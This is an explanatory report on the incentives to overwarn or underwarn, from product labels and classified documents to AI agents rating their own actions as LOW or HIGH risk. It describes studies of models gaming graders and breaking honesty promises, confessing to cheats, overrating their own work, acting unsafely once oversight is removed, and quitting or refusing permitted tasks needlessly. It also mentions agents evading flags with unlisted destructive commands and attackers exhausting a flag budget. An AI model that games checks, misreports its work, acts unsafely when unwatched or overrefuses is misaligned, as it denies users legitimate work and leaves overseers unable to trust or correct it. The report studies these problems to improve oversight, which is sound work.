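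A small change to the label's required wording can make needless warnings harder to issue. Rules that took effect in 2018 allowed a short warning that said a product could cause cancer or reproductive harm without naming a chemical. A company could print it without finding out what its product contained, and state regulators became concerned that businesses were using it as a precaution. Since January 2025, the rules have required new short warnings to name at least one chemical, with a transition period until 2028. A business now has to know, or at least guess, which chemical to name, but it can still put the warning on a product that poses no significant risk.

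Courts have begun to limit the warnings. In 2025 a federal court ruled that California couldn't require cancer warnings for food containing acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy foods are fried or baked. The National Law Review reports that the court found the warning controversial, because scientists disagree about the risk, and held the requirement unconstitutional. The state appealed. A cosmetics trade group brought a similar challenge over diethanolamine, an ingredient in some personal care products, and in June 2026 the state's attorney general agreed to a judgment in the group's favour. These rulings protect companies from having to give disputed warnings, but they don't punish a company that overwarns by choice.

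### When a warning makes a firm remove the hazard

Defenders of Proposition 65 reply that the law can work even if consumers don't read the labels, because a company that dislikes the label or fears a lawsuit can take the chemical out of its product. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 business leaders, and more than three-quarters said the law had prompted them to reformulate products.

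Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States following Enactment of California's Proposition 65*, used national blood and urine samples to compare people's exposure to chemicals before and after California listed them. Exposure to several listed chemicals fell, both in California and in the rest of the country. National manufacturers might well change a product everywhere instead of making a separate version for one state. But exposure could also have fallen because of federal rules, bad publicity or trends already under way.

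The same study shows how firms can avoid a warning without making people much safer. After California listed bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and receipt paper, levels in people's bodies fell by 15%, while levels of bisphenol S, a similar chemical, rose by 20%. California has since listed that chemical too. According to the National Law Review, bisphenol S accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025.

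Companies have an incentive to reformulate a product only if they want to avoid the warning label. If every product in a shop carries the same warning, a company loses few customers by adding one and gains little by removing the chemical. Overwarning can therefore weaken the incentive to reformulate, which is the law's best effect, as well as make the labels less useful to readers. An agent could likewise change its actions to avoid a HIGH flag. It might move files to the bin instead of deleting them, which would be a real improvement, or use an equally destructive command that the rules don't list.

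### Drug labels

Drug companies face lawsuits if they fail to warn of a side effect. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal approval of a drug's label didn't protect the manufacturer from such a claim. Patients are much less likely to sue over a label that lists too many side effects.

Duke, Friedlin and Ryan used a computer program to count the side effects listed on more than 5,600 US drug labels (*A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*, 2011). The average label listed about 70. Labels for commonly prescribed drugs averaged around 100, and one label listed 525.

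The count shows that the labels are long, but not how many of the entries are unnecessary. Because more people take a common drug, doctors will see more of its real side effects and more illnesses that patients would have had anyway. Under federal rules, manufacturers must list only events that they have some basis to think the drug caused. They can still be very cautious, because an event during a trial may meet that standard even if it is only weak evidence that the drug caused it.

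In Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments on advertisements, trivial side effects weakened the impression made by serious ones. If the same happens on labels, a company might be able to list more side effects to protect itself in court without losing many sales.

### Officials who overclassify documents

US officials mark their own documents Confidential if their release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The executive order that sets these severity levels tells officials not to classify information if they significantly doubt the need, and to choose the lower level if they are unsure between two.

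Officials who classify documents have the opposite incentive. In *Reducing Overclassification Through Accountability* (2011), Goitein and Shapiro of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, argue that officials risk their careers if they fail to protect a secret but risk almost nothing by classifying a harmless document. Classifying can also spare them embarrassment or scrutiny. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Other officials' estimates range from about half to 90%. These estimates are impressions, not counts from a random sample, but they come from people who had access to the documents.

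Goitein and Shapiro propose that officials fill in a short electronic form explaining each decision to classify. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, would carry out spot checks, and officials who repeatedly overclassified would face serious consequences. People who successfully challenged a marking could receive small cash awards.

The form works like Takáts's fee because it adds a little effort to every label. The spot check is more targeted, since it penalises only labels that turn out to be unjustified. If half of an official's markings are unjustified, a random check of just ten has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. But if inspectors checked only classified documents, officials would be safest classifying too little, so inspectors would have to sample unmarked documents as well.

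### Software vendors that score their own flaws

Software companies often publish a severity score when they disclose a security flaw in their own products. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), runs from 0 to 10 and divides flaws into low, medium, high and critical. A high score can embarrass the company and force its customers to make urgent repairs. Scoring a flaw low may cause trouble later if attackers exploit it, but many flaws never lead to a known attack.

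Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database also scored many of these flaws, so the scores can be compared. In 2023 the security company VulnCheck examined about 120,000 entries in the database. About 25,000 had scores from both the database's analysts and an outside source, usually the vendor, and the two scores differed in about 56% of those cases. For example, Microsoft gave a Windows flaw that could crash a server a score of 7.5 (high), while the database's analysts gave it 9.1 (critical).

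A difference between the vendor's score and the government's doesn't show which was wrong. The government's analysts often had less information than the vendor and assumed the worst when details were missing. In another 2023 case, they gave a bug in the file-transfer program curl a score of 9.8. They cut it to 3.3 after Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected that the bug wasn't a security flaw. Stenberg had an interest in a low score, but he was largely right.

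People would disagree about some scores even if they had no stake in the result. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked people who use the system to score the same flaws twice. In the follow-up, 68% of the 59 participants gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. Random error should push vendors' scores up as often as down, so evidence of bias would have to come from the direction of the differences. VulnCheck's count of conflicting scores doesn't separate cases where the vendor's score was higher from cases where it was lower. The case that vendors understate their flaws therefore rests more on their incentives than on measurement, and it is weaker than the case that banks report too much.

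### Which penalties produce which error

A single condition covers both errors. Let p be the chance that a danger is real, and c the cost of warning about it. Let A be the expected penalty for silence about a real danger, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, and let B be the expected penalty for a needless warning. Someone who cares only about these costs will warn when p × A is greater than c + (1 − p) × B, which means when:

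p > (c + B) ÷ (A + B)

Takáts's bank has B = 0. The table applies the condition to the earlier example, in which the chance of laundering was 8.3% after a high signal and 0.11% after a low one.

| Penalty for silence (A) | Penalty for a needless warning (B) | Cost of warning (c) | Warns if p is above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0 | $100 | 0.1% | Reports everything |
| $10,000 | $0 | $100 | 1% | Reports only high signals |
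| $100,000 | $1,000 | $100 | 1.1% | Reports only high signals |
| $100,000 | $0 | $10,000 | 10% | Reports nothing |

When only silence is penalized, heavy penalties lead people to overstate their risks, as in the first row. Cutting those penalties by nine-tenths restores selective reporting, as does keeping them and adding a much smaller penalty for needless warnings. A regulator could create the smaller penalty by checking one report in ten and charging $10,000 for each checked report that had no reasonable basis.

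In the last row, a warning hurts the vendor whether or not it is true, so the vendor does better by staying silent even when the danger is fairly likely. Raising A would make the vendor warn more often, while a penalty for needless warnings would make it warn even less. Because the same change can correct one rater's bias and worsen another's, a regulator needs to know whether a rater overstates or understates risk before changing the penalties.

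## What pushes an agent to flag too much or too little

Even when an agent judges a danger correctly, it can flag too much or too little because of the habits it learned from training rewards, the definitions people wrote for it, or pressure from the customers and lawyers of the company that sells it. Fines and threats to careers, which distort the reports of banks and officials, don't affect an agent directly.

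### Training rewards

Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (often a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The condition for when a bank or a vendor warns, p > (c + B) ÷ (A + B), also applies to an agent if A, B and c are measured in lost reward. A is then the expected penalty for leaving a real danger unflagged, B is the expected penalty for a needless flag, and c is the reward the agent loses because a flag interrupts its work.

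Suppose a finished task earns one point, and one HIGH flag in ten ends in a refusal and a failed task, so c is 0.1. If the trainer deducts 100 points for every missed danger and nothing for a needless flag, the agent scores best by flagging any action with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. The base rate in the running example is 0.2%, so the agent would flag even an average action. If the trainer deducts only one point for a missed danger and notices only half of them, A is 0.5, and the agent scores best by flagging only actions with more than a 20% chance of harm.

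A model can also learn to aim for whatever it believes its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency by training two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor.

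The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions thus grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 later.

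These models were unfinished, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested, which did not include rating risks. But a grader can score a risk label too. A model with this habit might mark everything HIGH if it believed its grader punishes missed dangers, or LOW if it believed its grader rewards finished work.

### Broad definitions

An agent can also overflag by following its instructions. The OpenHands table rates file deletion and system commands in general HIGH, and one of the project's diagrams shortens this to "Delete, execute". Taken literally, that makes running a program's own tests a HIGH action. Listing a folder with a shell command is LOW if judged by its effect but HIGH if judged by its type. If the trainer punishes only ratings that are too low, the model will probably learn to choose HIGH whenever both levels fit.

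This is probably the easiest cause to fix, because a developer can rewrite a definition without retraining the model. For example, HIGH could mean "destroys something the user can't recover within an hour". That wording would move the temporary cache to LOW and leave an unsaved manuscript at HIGH. But the agent would then have to estimate harm instead of recognising a type of command, and it may estimate badly even with no incentive to misreport.

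### A developer who wants an approval on record

A developer may want many prompts because, if the user clicked "approve" on an action marked HIGH, the developer can argue that the user accepted the risk. A needless prompt gives the user no such legal advantage. The developer therefore has the same motive for defensive reporting as a bank, except that the agent writes the reports.

This argument is about to become more important in the European Union. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Its preamble treats AI providers as manufacturers whether their software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Free, open-source software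 is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

Under the directive, a contract can't exclude liability to the injured person, so a clause in the terms of service won't protect the developer. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, and a logged approval of a HIGH action could be evidence of fault.

A user's approval would be weak evidence if people approve such prompts automatically. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. An approval may also help the manufacturer only against claims by the person who gave it. If an agent deletes photos belonging to the user's flatmate, the user is a third party to the flatmate's claim, and a third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

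The agent's log could also matter in court, because a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. A destructive action marked LOW would look bad for the manufacturer, while a thousand harmless actions marked HIGH would probably do little damage. A cautious lawyer might therefore favour the instruction "if in doubt, mark it HIGH". This is a guess about incentives, since no court has yet applied the new rules.

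The pressure is also uneven, because the directive covers only some losses. People can claim for injury, for damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and for the destruction of private data, such as family photos. They can't claim under it for data used for work, such as a company's database, or for purely financial losses, such as money an agent spends badly. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such financial losses themselves. For a coding agent used at work, the directive therefore adds little reason to overflag, though contracts or other national laws might.

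Many governments are late in turning the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that three of the 27 member states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft legislation, seven were at an early stage and five had made no publicly known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) pointed out that Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new ones, which matters for agents because developers update them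 often.

A separate AI liability directive might have closed some of the gaps, but the European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were still arguing about whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Unfinished tasks and impatient users

The same developer also has reasons to want fewer flags. A HIGH flag stops the agent's work, and if nobody is at the keyboard, the task may stay unfinished for hours. OpenAI's Codex reviewer team gave this as a reason for not letting the main agent judge its own requests. Users dislike interruptions too, and many Claude Code users have turned the prompts off. If a developer trains an agent on users' ratings, or releases whichever version users prefer, flags could become rarer without anyone intending it.

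Medical disclaimers in chatbot answers may be an example. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models from several companies on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. It counted answers with a disclaimer, meaning a statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The share was 26.3% for the 2022 model, 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. When asked about mammograms, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a disclaimer 11.7% of the time in its May 2024 version, 1.7% in August and never in November.

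Sharma and colleagues suggest that disclaimers may have declined because developers put fluency and user engagement first, but they couldn't establish the cause. Models that diagnosed the images more accurately also gave fewer disclaimers, so some of the decline could reflect better answers.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper gives an average of 1.05% for images in 2025, but its figures for that year's four models average about 10%, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers on 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images.

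The researchers also did not count advice to see a doctor, which may be a more useful warning than a disclaimer. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. Only 11% contained a disclaimer, but 85% recommended seeing a professional. Disclaimer rates showed no clear trend from older to newer models. Twenty-one models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%.

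Specific warnings were much more common than stock ones. Of 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines, a group of habit-forming sedatives, 539 warned about dependence, set a time limit or advised trying something else first. The models mostly dropped the generic medical disclaimer and kept the warnings specific to the drug, which would please a critic of overwarning. The missing disclaimers are therefore weak evidence that models have learned to hide risks. They are better evidence that the rate of a warning can change a great deal between versions, which developers would miss unless they counted.

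### How a small bias inflates labels

A slight bias can spoil a severity scale even when the agent knows exactly how severe each action is. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel explained why in a 1982 model where an informed sender faces no direct penalty for any message and has interests slightly different from the reader's.

In this version, the severity s of an action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent sees s and picks a label. The reader sees only the label and chooses how much caution to apply, y. The reader wants y to equal s, so the reader's loss is (y − s)². The agent prefers slightly more caution, perhaps because its training punished missed risks, so its loss is (y − s − b)², where the bias b is 0.05.

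Suppose the reader starts by assuming that LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH each cover a third of the severity scale, and responds to each with a level of caution at the middle of its range: 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. An action with a severity of 0.30 should be LOW. But the agent aims for a caution of 0.35, which is closer to 0.50 than to 0.17, so it chooses MEDIUM. For the same reason, it starts using HIGH at a severity of 0.62 instead of 0.67, so HIGH now covers 38% of actions.

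The reader eventually notices that HIGH actions have become milder and responds less strongly. The agent then has to use HIGH for even milder actions to get the caution it wants, and the share rises to 42%, then 45%. This stops only when the agent, at each cut-off, is indifferent between the two neighbouring labels. If the lower level has width v and the upper one has width w, the middles of the two levels lie v ÷ 2 below the cut-off and w ÷ 2 above it. The agent's preferred caution, which is b above the cut-off, must be halfway between those middles, so:

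w − v = 4b

Each level is therefore 0.2 wider than the one below. If the lowest has width v, three levels fill the whole scale when v + (v + 0.2) + (v + 0.4) = 1, which makes v about 0.13. The cut-offs are then near 0.13 and 0.47, and HIGH covers more than half of all actions. At most three levels are possible, because four would need 4v + 1.2 = 1, which makes v negative.

| | No bias, equal levels | Agent wants more caution (b = 0.05) | Agent wants less caution (b = −0.05) |
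|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| MEDIUM | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| HIGH | 33% | 53% | 13% |
| Reader's average loss | 0.0093 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |

The labels are still useful, since a reader without them would have an average loss of 0.083. But they get worse quickly as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.1, at most two levels can be informative, and once the bias reaches 0.25, the labels carry no information. Adding a CRITICAL level above HIGH wouldn't help an agent with a bias of 0.05, because at most three levels can be informative at that bias.

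Real flags differ from those in the model. Most of an agent's actions are harmless, so severity isn't spread evenly, and a user can usually only approve or refuse. When readers begin to discount its labels, a trained agent also won't inflate them further unless it is retrained on how users respond or a developer rewrites its instructions to win back their attention. Readers can't remove the bias by discounting the labels, since this may cause further inflation.

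### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests a way to keep the reward for a task from distorting what a model reports about its own work. After giving its answer, the model is asked to write a separate output called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated does not lose reward by admitting it.

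OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model disobeyed its instructions and then didn't confess was 4.4%. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model obeyed. The share of its misbehaviour that it failed to confess to would be about 9% if it disobeyed half the time, and 44% if it disobeyed a tenth of the time.

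A second experiment tested what happens when the grader is easy to fool, using a weak model to grade both answers and confessions. One task asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words in turn. A model could cheat by writing "(12)" after a sentence of a different length, then admit in the confession that the count was wrong. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, which became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the grader.

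Critics doubt that the training made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and most failed confessions resulted from confusion, so the training may have taught the model to be more thorough. They also question whether the method would work for subtle misbehaviour. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing a well-hidden trick, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an admission and marking it inaccurate. The model then scores better by confessing to a few small faults and omitting the trick, so a reader would see the trivial risks but not the serious one. Trainers could respond by giving a large bonus for the worst fault that a model truthfully admits.

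OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. The experiments tested compliance reports that the model wrote after answering, not severity levels that it assigned before acting. A confession comes too late to stop the task, but a truthful HIGH can stop it, so scoring the label separately isn't enough to remove the motive to underflag. During training, a developer could let every action run in a sandbox, whatever its label, and then score the label against the damage the action caused. The label would then have no effect on the task reward.

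Another approach is to attach a penalty to flagging, but one no larger than the expected penalty for staying silent. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the principle for law enforcement in 1994. If offenders face a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of getting caught, the state can offer a fine of just under $100 to anyone who reports their own offence. Offenders then do slightly better by reporting, the law deters offences about as much as before, and the state doesn't have to investigate the people who come forward.

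Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a task, and the trainer catches one in ten unflagged dangerous actions and deducts five points for each. An agent that hides the danger expects 1 − 0.5, or half a point. If it flags the action and the user refuses, it gets nothing, so it does better by hiding the danger. The trainer can make flagging the better choice by awarding slightly more than half a point when a truthful flag stops a task. A full point would be too much, because the agent could then earn as much by proposing something dangerous and flagging it as by doing the work.

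Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, an offender who confesses is still penalised for the offence, while a model that confesses keeps whatever reward it won by cheating. Their scheme therefore preserves deterrence, whereas with model confessions only the task reward can deter cheating.

### Rewards for accurate probabilities

A trainer can also ask the agent for a probability and use a scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to someone who reports what they really believe. The simplest is the quadratic or Brier rule. If the agent reports a chance r that an action will do harm, its loss is (1 − r)² if harm follows and r² if it doesn't. When the true chance is p, the average loss is:

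p × (1 − p) + (r − p)²

The agent can't change the first part. The second is zero only if r equals p, so the agent loses points for either exaggerating or understating. The developer can then turn probabilities into severity levels, taking the size of the harm into account, so the agent doesn't have to decide what counts as HIGH.

The incentive to report risk accurately is weaker when dangers are rare. If 0.2% of actions cause harm, an agent that always reports zero risk has an average loss of 0.002, so even a perfect forecaster would do only 0.002 better. The trainer could instead use a logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite loss when the agent reports zero risk and harm occurs. Or the trainer could add more dangerous actions to the practice tasks, but if half of the practice actions are dangerous, the agent may learn to expect danger half the time. It will then overflag in real work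 unless the developer corrects its reports.

Other rewards can still distort the risk an agent reports. Suppose the trainer multiplies the quadratic loss by 10, but raising r from 0 to 1 also adds one point to the agent's loss, because cautious reports lead to unfinished tasks. The agent then minimises 10 × (r − p)² + r, and its best report is p − 0.05, or zero if p is below 0.05. It therefore understates risks of 5% or more by five percentage points and reports smaller risks as zero, including the 400 doubtful actions in the running example, each with a 0.5% chance of harm. Multiplying the quadratic loss by 1,000 instead of 10 would reduce the maximum error to 0.05 percentage points.

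An agent is mathematically guaranteed to score best by reporting honestly, but it may still not learn to estimate risks well. The trainer also has to know what happened. If a user refuses an action, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, so the trainer would need to run the action in a sandbox or have someone assess it.

### A fee or a budget for flags

The trainer can apply Takáts's second remedy for banks, a fee for each report, directly by deducting a small amount from the agent's reward for every HIGH label. In the example where 400 extra flags reduce q from 90% to 80%, each extra flag takes a half-minute to read and reduces protection by 16 × 0.00025 × 960, or about 3.8 half-minutes. A fee that covers both would be about 4.8 half-minutes. A doubtful flag saves only 4.3 half-minutes, so the agent would leave it out. It would flag an action only if the chance of harm was above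 about 0.56%.

Deducting points for every flag would make an agent that already flags too little flag even less. A trainer who can check the flags could instead deduct points only for needless ones. This would resemble the spot checks proposed for classified documents.

A budget limits the number of flags instead of penalizing each one. In the Crawford and Sobel example, suppose the agent has to mark a third of a long series of actions HIGH, a third MEDIUM and a third LOW. It still wants more caution about every action, but if it marks a mild action HIGH, it has to give a worse one a lower rating. It therefore does best by ranking the actions honestly, and the reader's average loss returns to 0.0093. The same budget would also lead an agent that wants slightly less caution to rank honestly.

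A flag budget works only if the developer knows roughly how many actions deserve each level. A budget of 56 HIGH flags per 10,000 actions might suit ordinary programming, but the agent could use it up in one morning of repairing a live database. The agent also rates its actions one at a time, so it has to guess whether a riskier one is coming. An attacker could exhaust the budget by provoking a series of harmless deletions before the harmful action.

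Takáts's argument for a fee and this argument for a budget are both theoretical, and OpenHands's documented confirmation policies include neither. A developer could try a budget only during training, so that a deployed agent about to delete something important never runs out of flags. Another option is a fee that starts at zero and rises with each HIGH label in a session, which would discourage routine use but still let the agent flag many actions in an unusually dangerous session.

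## How well agents rate the severity of their own actions

An agent with no reason to exaggerate or hide a risk can still misjudge it. To label an action correctly, it has to know that such actions can do harm, notice that the danger is present in this case, and judge the action fairly even though it has just chosen it. Models are very good at identifying which kinds of actions can do harm, but much less reliable at applying that knowledge to their own work.

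### Knowing about a risk and noticing it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models, most of them from 2024. They ran agents in a simulation, where a language model made up the tools' responses, and kept 328 records in which an agent had done something risky. They then turned each record into three tests:

| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rate |
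|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a short description is risky, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they matter | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the full record of an agent's steps is risky | 78.2% on average (60.3–88.4%) |
| Execution | Take over just before the risky step and continue safely | 13.3% on average (4.8–25.6%) |

All 328 cases were risky, so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. These tests measure recall but not overflagging. The execution scores are low partly because Tang and colleagues picked situations in which agents had already gone wrong and counted an agent as passing only if it got the highest possible safety score.

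A later test also found that models have good general knowledge of risk. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), OpenAI's o1 and human annotators separately read descriptions of tools and labelled each tool's sensitivity and other properties. Their agreement was 0.95, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one of the few disagreements, the humans rated a tool for opening web pages as moderately sensitive because it could lead to phishing, while o1 rated it low.

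Tang and colleagues recovered much of the missing judgement by using the same model in a different role. They gave a second copy an abstract summary of what the agent was about to do and asked it to object to anything risky. Averaged over eight models, this raised the execution pass rate from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% when the agent was only told to be safe. These pass rates don't show how often the second copy would object to a harmless action.

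### Six features that make an action riskier

These models are now old. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, tested 20 mostly newer ones. They started with 157 records of agents doing ordinary work, with no attacker involved, and cut each one off at a moment when the next step mattered. They then rewrote the situations, usually changing one of six features that affect how risky an action is:

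| Feature | Less risky | More risky |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity: how bad the direct result is | Emailing a wrong meeting time | Emailing leaked passwords |
| Scale: how many people or things it touches | One recipient | All employees |
| Target susceptibility: how sensitive or defenceless the target is | Operational logs | Health records |
| System dependency: how much else relies on the target | A personal draft | A company-wide email template |
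| Oversight: whether anyone can stop it first | A mandatory confirmation prompt | Automatic execution |
| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo it | A file moved to the bin | Confidential information posted publicly |

OpenHands' severity table sorts actions by type of operation, so it misses most of these differences. An email the agent sends through an API would be rated MEDIUM whether it goes to one colleague or to every employee.

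In about half of the 1,249 items in the final set, the agent could safely do what the user asked. In the rest, doing exactly what the user asked would cause harm, so the agent had to ask, refuse or suggest something else. Each of the 20 models tested wrote its thoughts and then its next action, and a panel of three of those models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged both. To check for favouritism, Shang and colleagues substituted another model whenever a judge would have rated a model from its own company. This changed the share of actions judged safe by at most two percentage points.

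Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models in the study, acted unsafely in 5–7% of items with a safe option and 27–40% of items without one. The table covers the items without a safe option. Its last two columns are estimates based on the paper's percentages.

| Model | Recognised the risk | Acted unsafely after recognising it | Acted unsafely without recognising it |
|---|---|---|---|
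| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 13% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 66% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73% | 15% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 17% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 17% | 78% |

"Recognised" here means that the model treated something as a reason for concern, not just mentioned it as a fact. Models that drew no conclusion from what they noted, such as that a file contained phone numbers, acted unsafely 75–95% of the time, about as often as models that noticed nothing. Recognition may not cause the safer behaviour, though, since obvious risks are probably easier both to spot and to avoid.

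A risk flag could help most when the agent recognises a risk but acts anyway. If agents had labelled every risk they recognised as HIGH, a person would have had a chance to stop between 26% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 52% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the unsafe actions. The rest would probably have run with a LOW label, because the agent had not recognised any risk. These estimates are rough, because human annotators agreed with a larger panel of model judges on whether an action was safe in 79% of cases, but on how well the agent had recognised the risk in only 68%.

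The models failed most often when oversight changed. Shang and colleagues took cases that a model had handled safely and removed the check that could have stopped the action. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases. When they instead increased the number of people or things affected, the model acted unsafely in 14 of 78.

In one case, a user asked the agent to send a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers to an outside marketing agency. Eight of the nine models stopped to check, refused or looked for another way. When the user said in advance that they would be unavailable and that "standard marketing contact info" could be shared, all nine models sent the file. Most of them now described the same data as standard contact information.

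Some of that change is reasonable, because the user had given permission. But the data were no less sensitive, and nobody was left to catch a mistake. If a severity label changed as these descriptions did, the agent would underflag most when working unattended. The samples are small, with about ten cases per model, and the models differed a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in two of ten cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven of 13.

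### Needless refusals and questions

The items with a safe option show how often models are too cautious. Frontier models refused needlessly in 0.5–2.9% of the items they handled safely. RealSafe-R1 32B, which was trained specifically to behave more safely, did so in 10.7%. It also acted unsafely more often than four of the five frontier models when there was no safe option. In Swets and colleagues' terms, the frontier models were more accurate, and RealSafe-R1's extra refusals didn't make up for its weaker judgement.

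Asking the user to confirm something harmless is closer to a needless flag than a needless refusal is. *AURA-Eval* counts such a question as a safe response that isn't a refusal. Frontier models mostly carried out the request or gathered more information in harmless cases, but even a 5% rate of needless questions would be as high as the false-alarm rate in the worse version of the running example.

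How often an agent stops also depends heavily on its instructions. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and possible dangers. One version of the prompt told the agent that it could quit, and another told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. A language model then scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

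| Model and instruction | Tasks it quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, no mention of quitting | – | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, may quit | 34% | 1.46 | 1.06 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, must quit if unsure | 72% | 2.22 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5, no mention of quitting | – | 1.78 | 1.96 |
| GPT-5, may quit | 0.7% | 1.75 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5, must quit if unsure | 12% | 2.11 | 1.91 |

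With the strict instruction, the two models were about equally safe, but Claude 4 Sonnet quit six times as often and was much less helpful. An instruction such as "mark it HIGH if in doubt" could therefore produce a manageable number of prompts with one model and far too many with another. A developer who changes the model should expect the number of flags to change even if the instructions stay the same.

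### Overconfidence about success

Models also tend to overrate their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent running on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
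| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models also overestimate their own performance. *AgentTime* (October 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their final scores by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that had scored below 50%.

Whether an action succeeds doesn't determine how severe it is, since a command that erases a production database can work perfectly. In the flagging rule, overconfidence mainly lowers the agent's estimate of p, the chance that an action does harm, and has less effect on L, the size of the loss. Overconfidence matters most for honest mistakes. For example, an agent that is too sure it has found the test copy of a database will label the deletion LOW.

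Asking reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The share of failed solutions that reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it became more pessimistic without getting better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, but that difference could be due to chance. A developer could similarly ask the agent what an action might damage before asking for a severity level, though this might just produce more HIGH labels.

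### Rating an action the model has just taken

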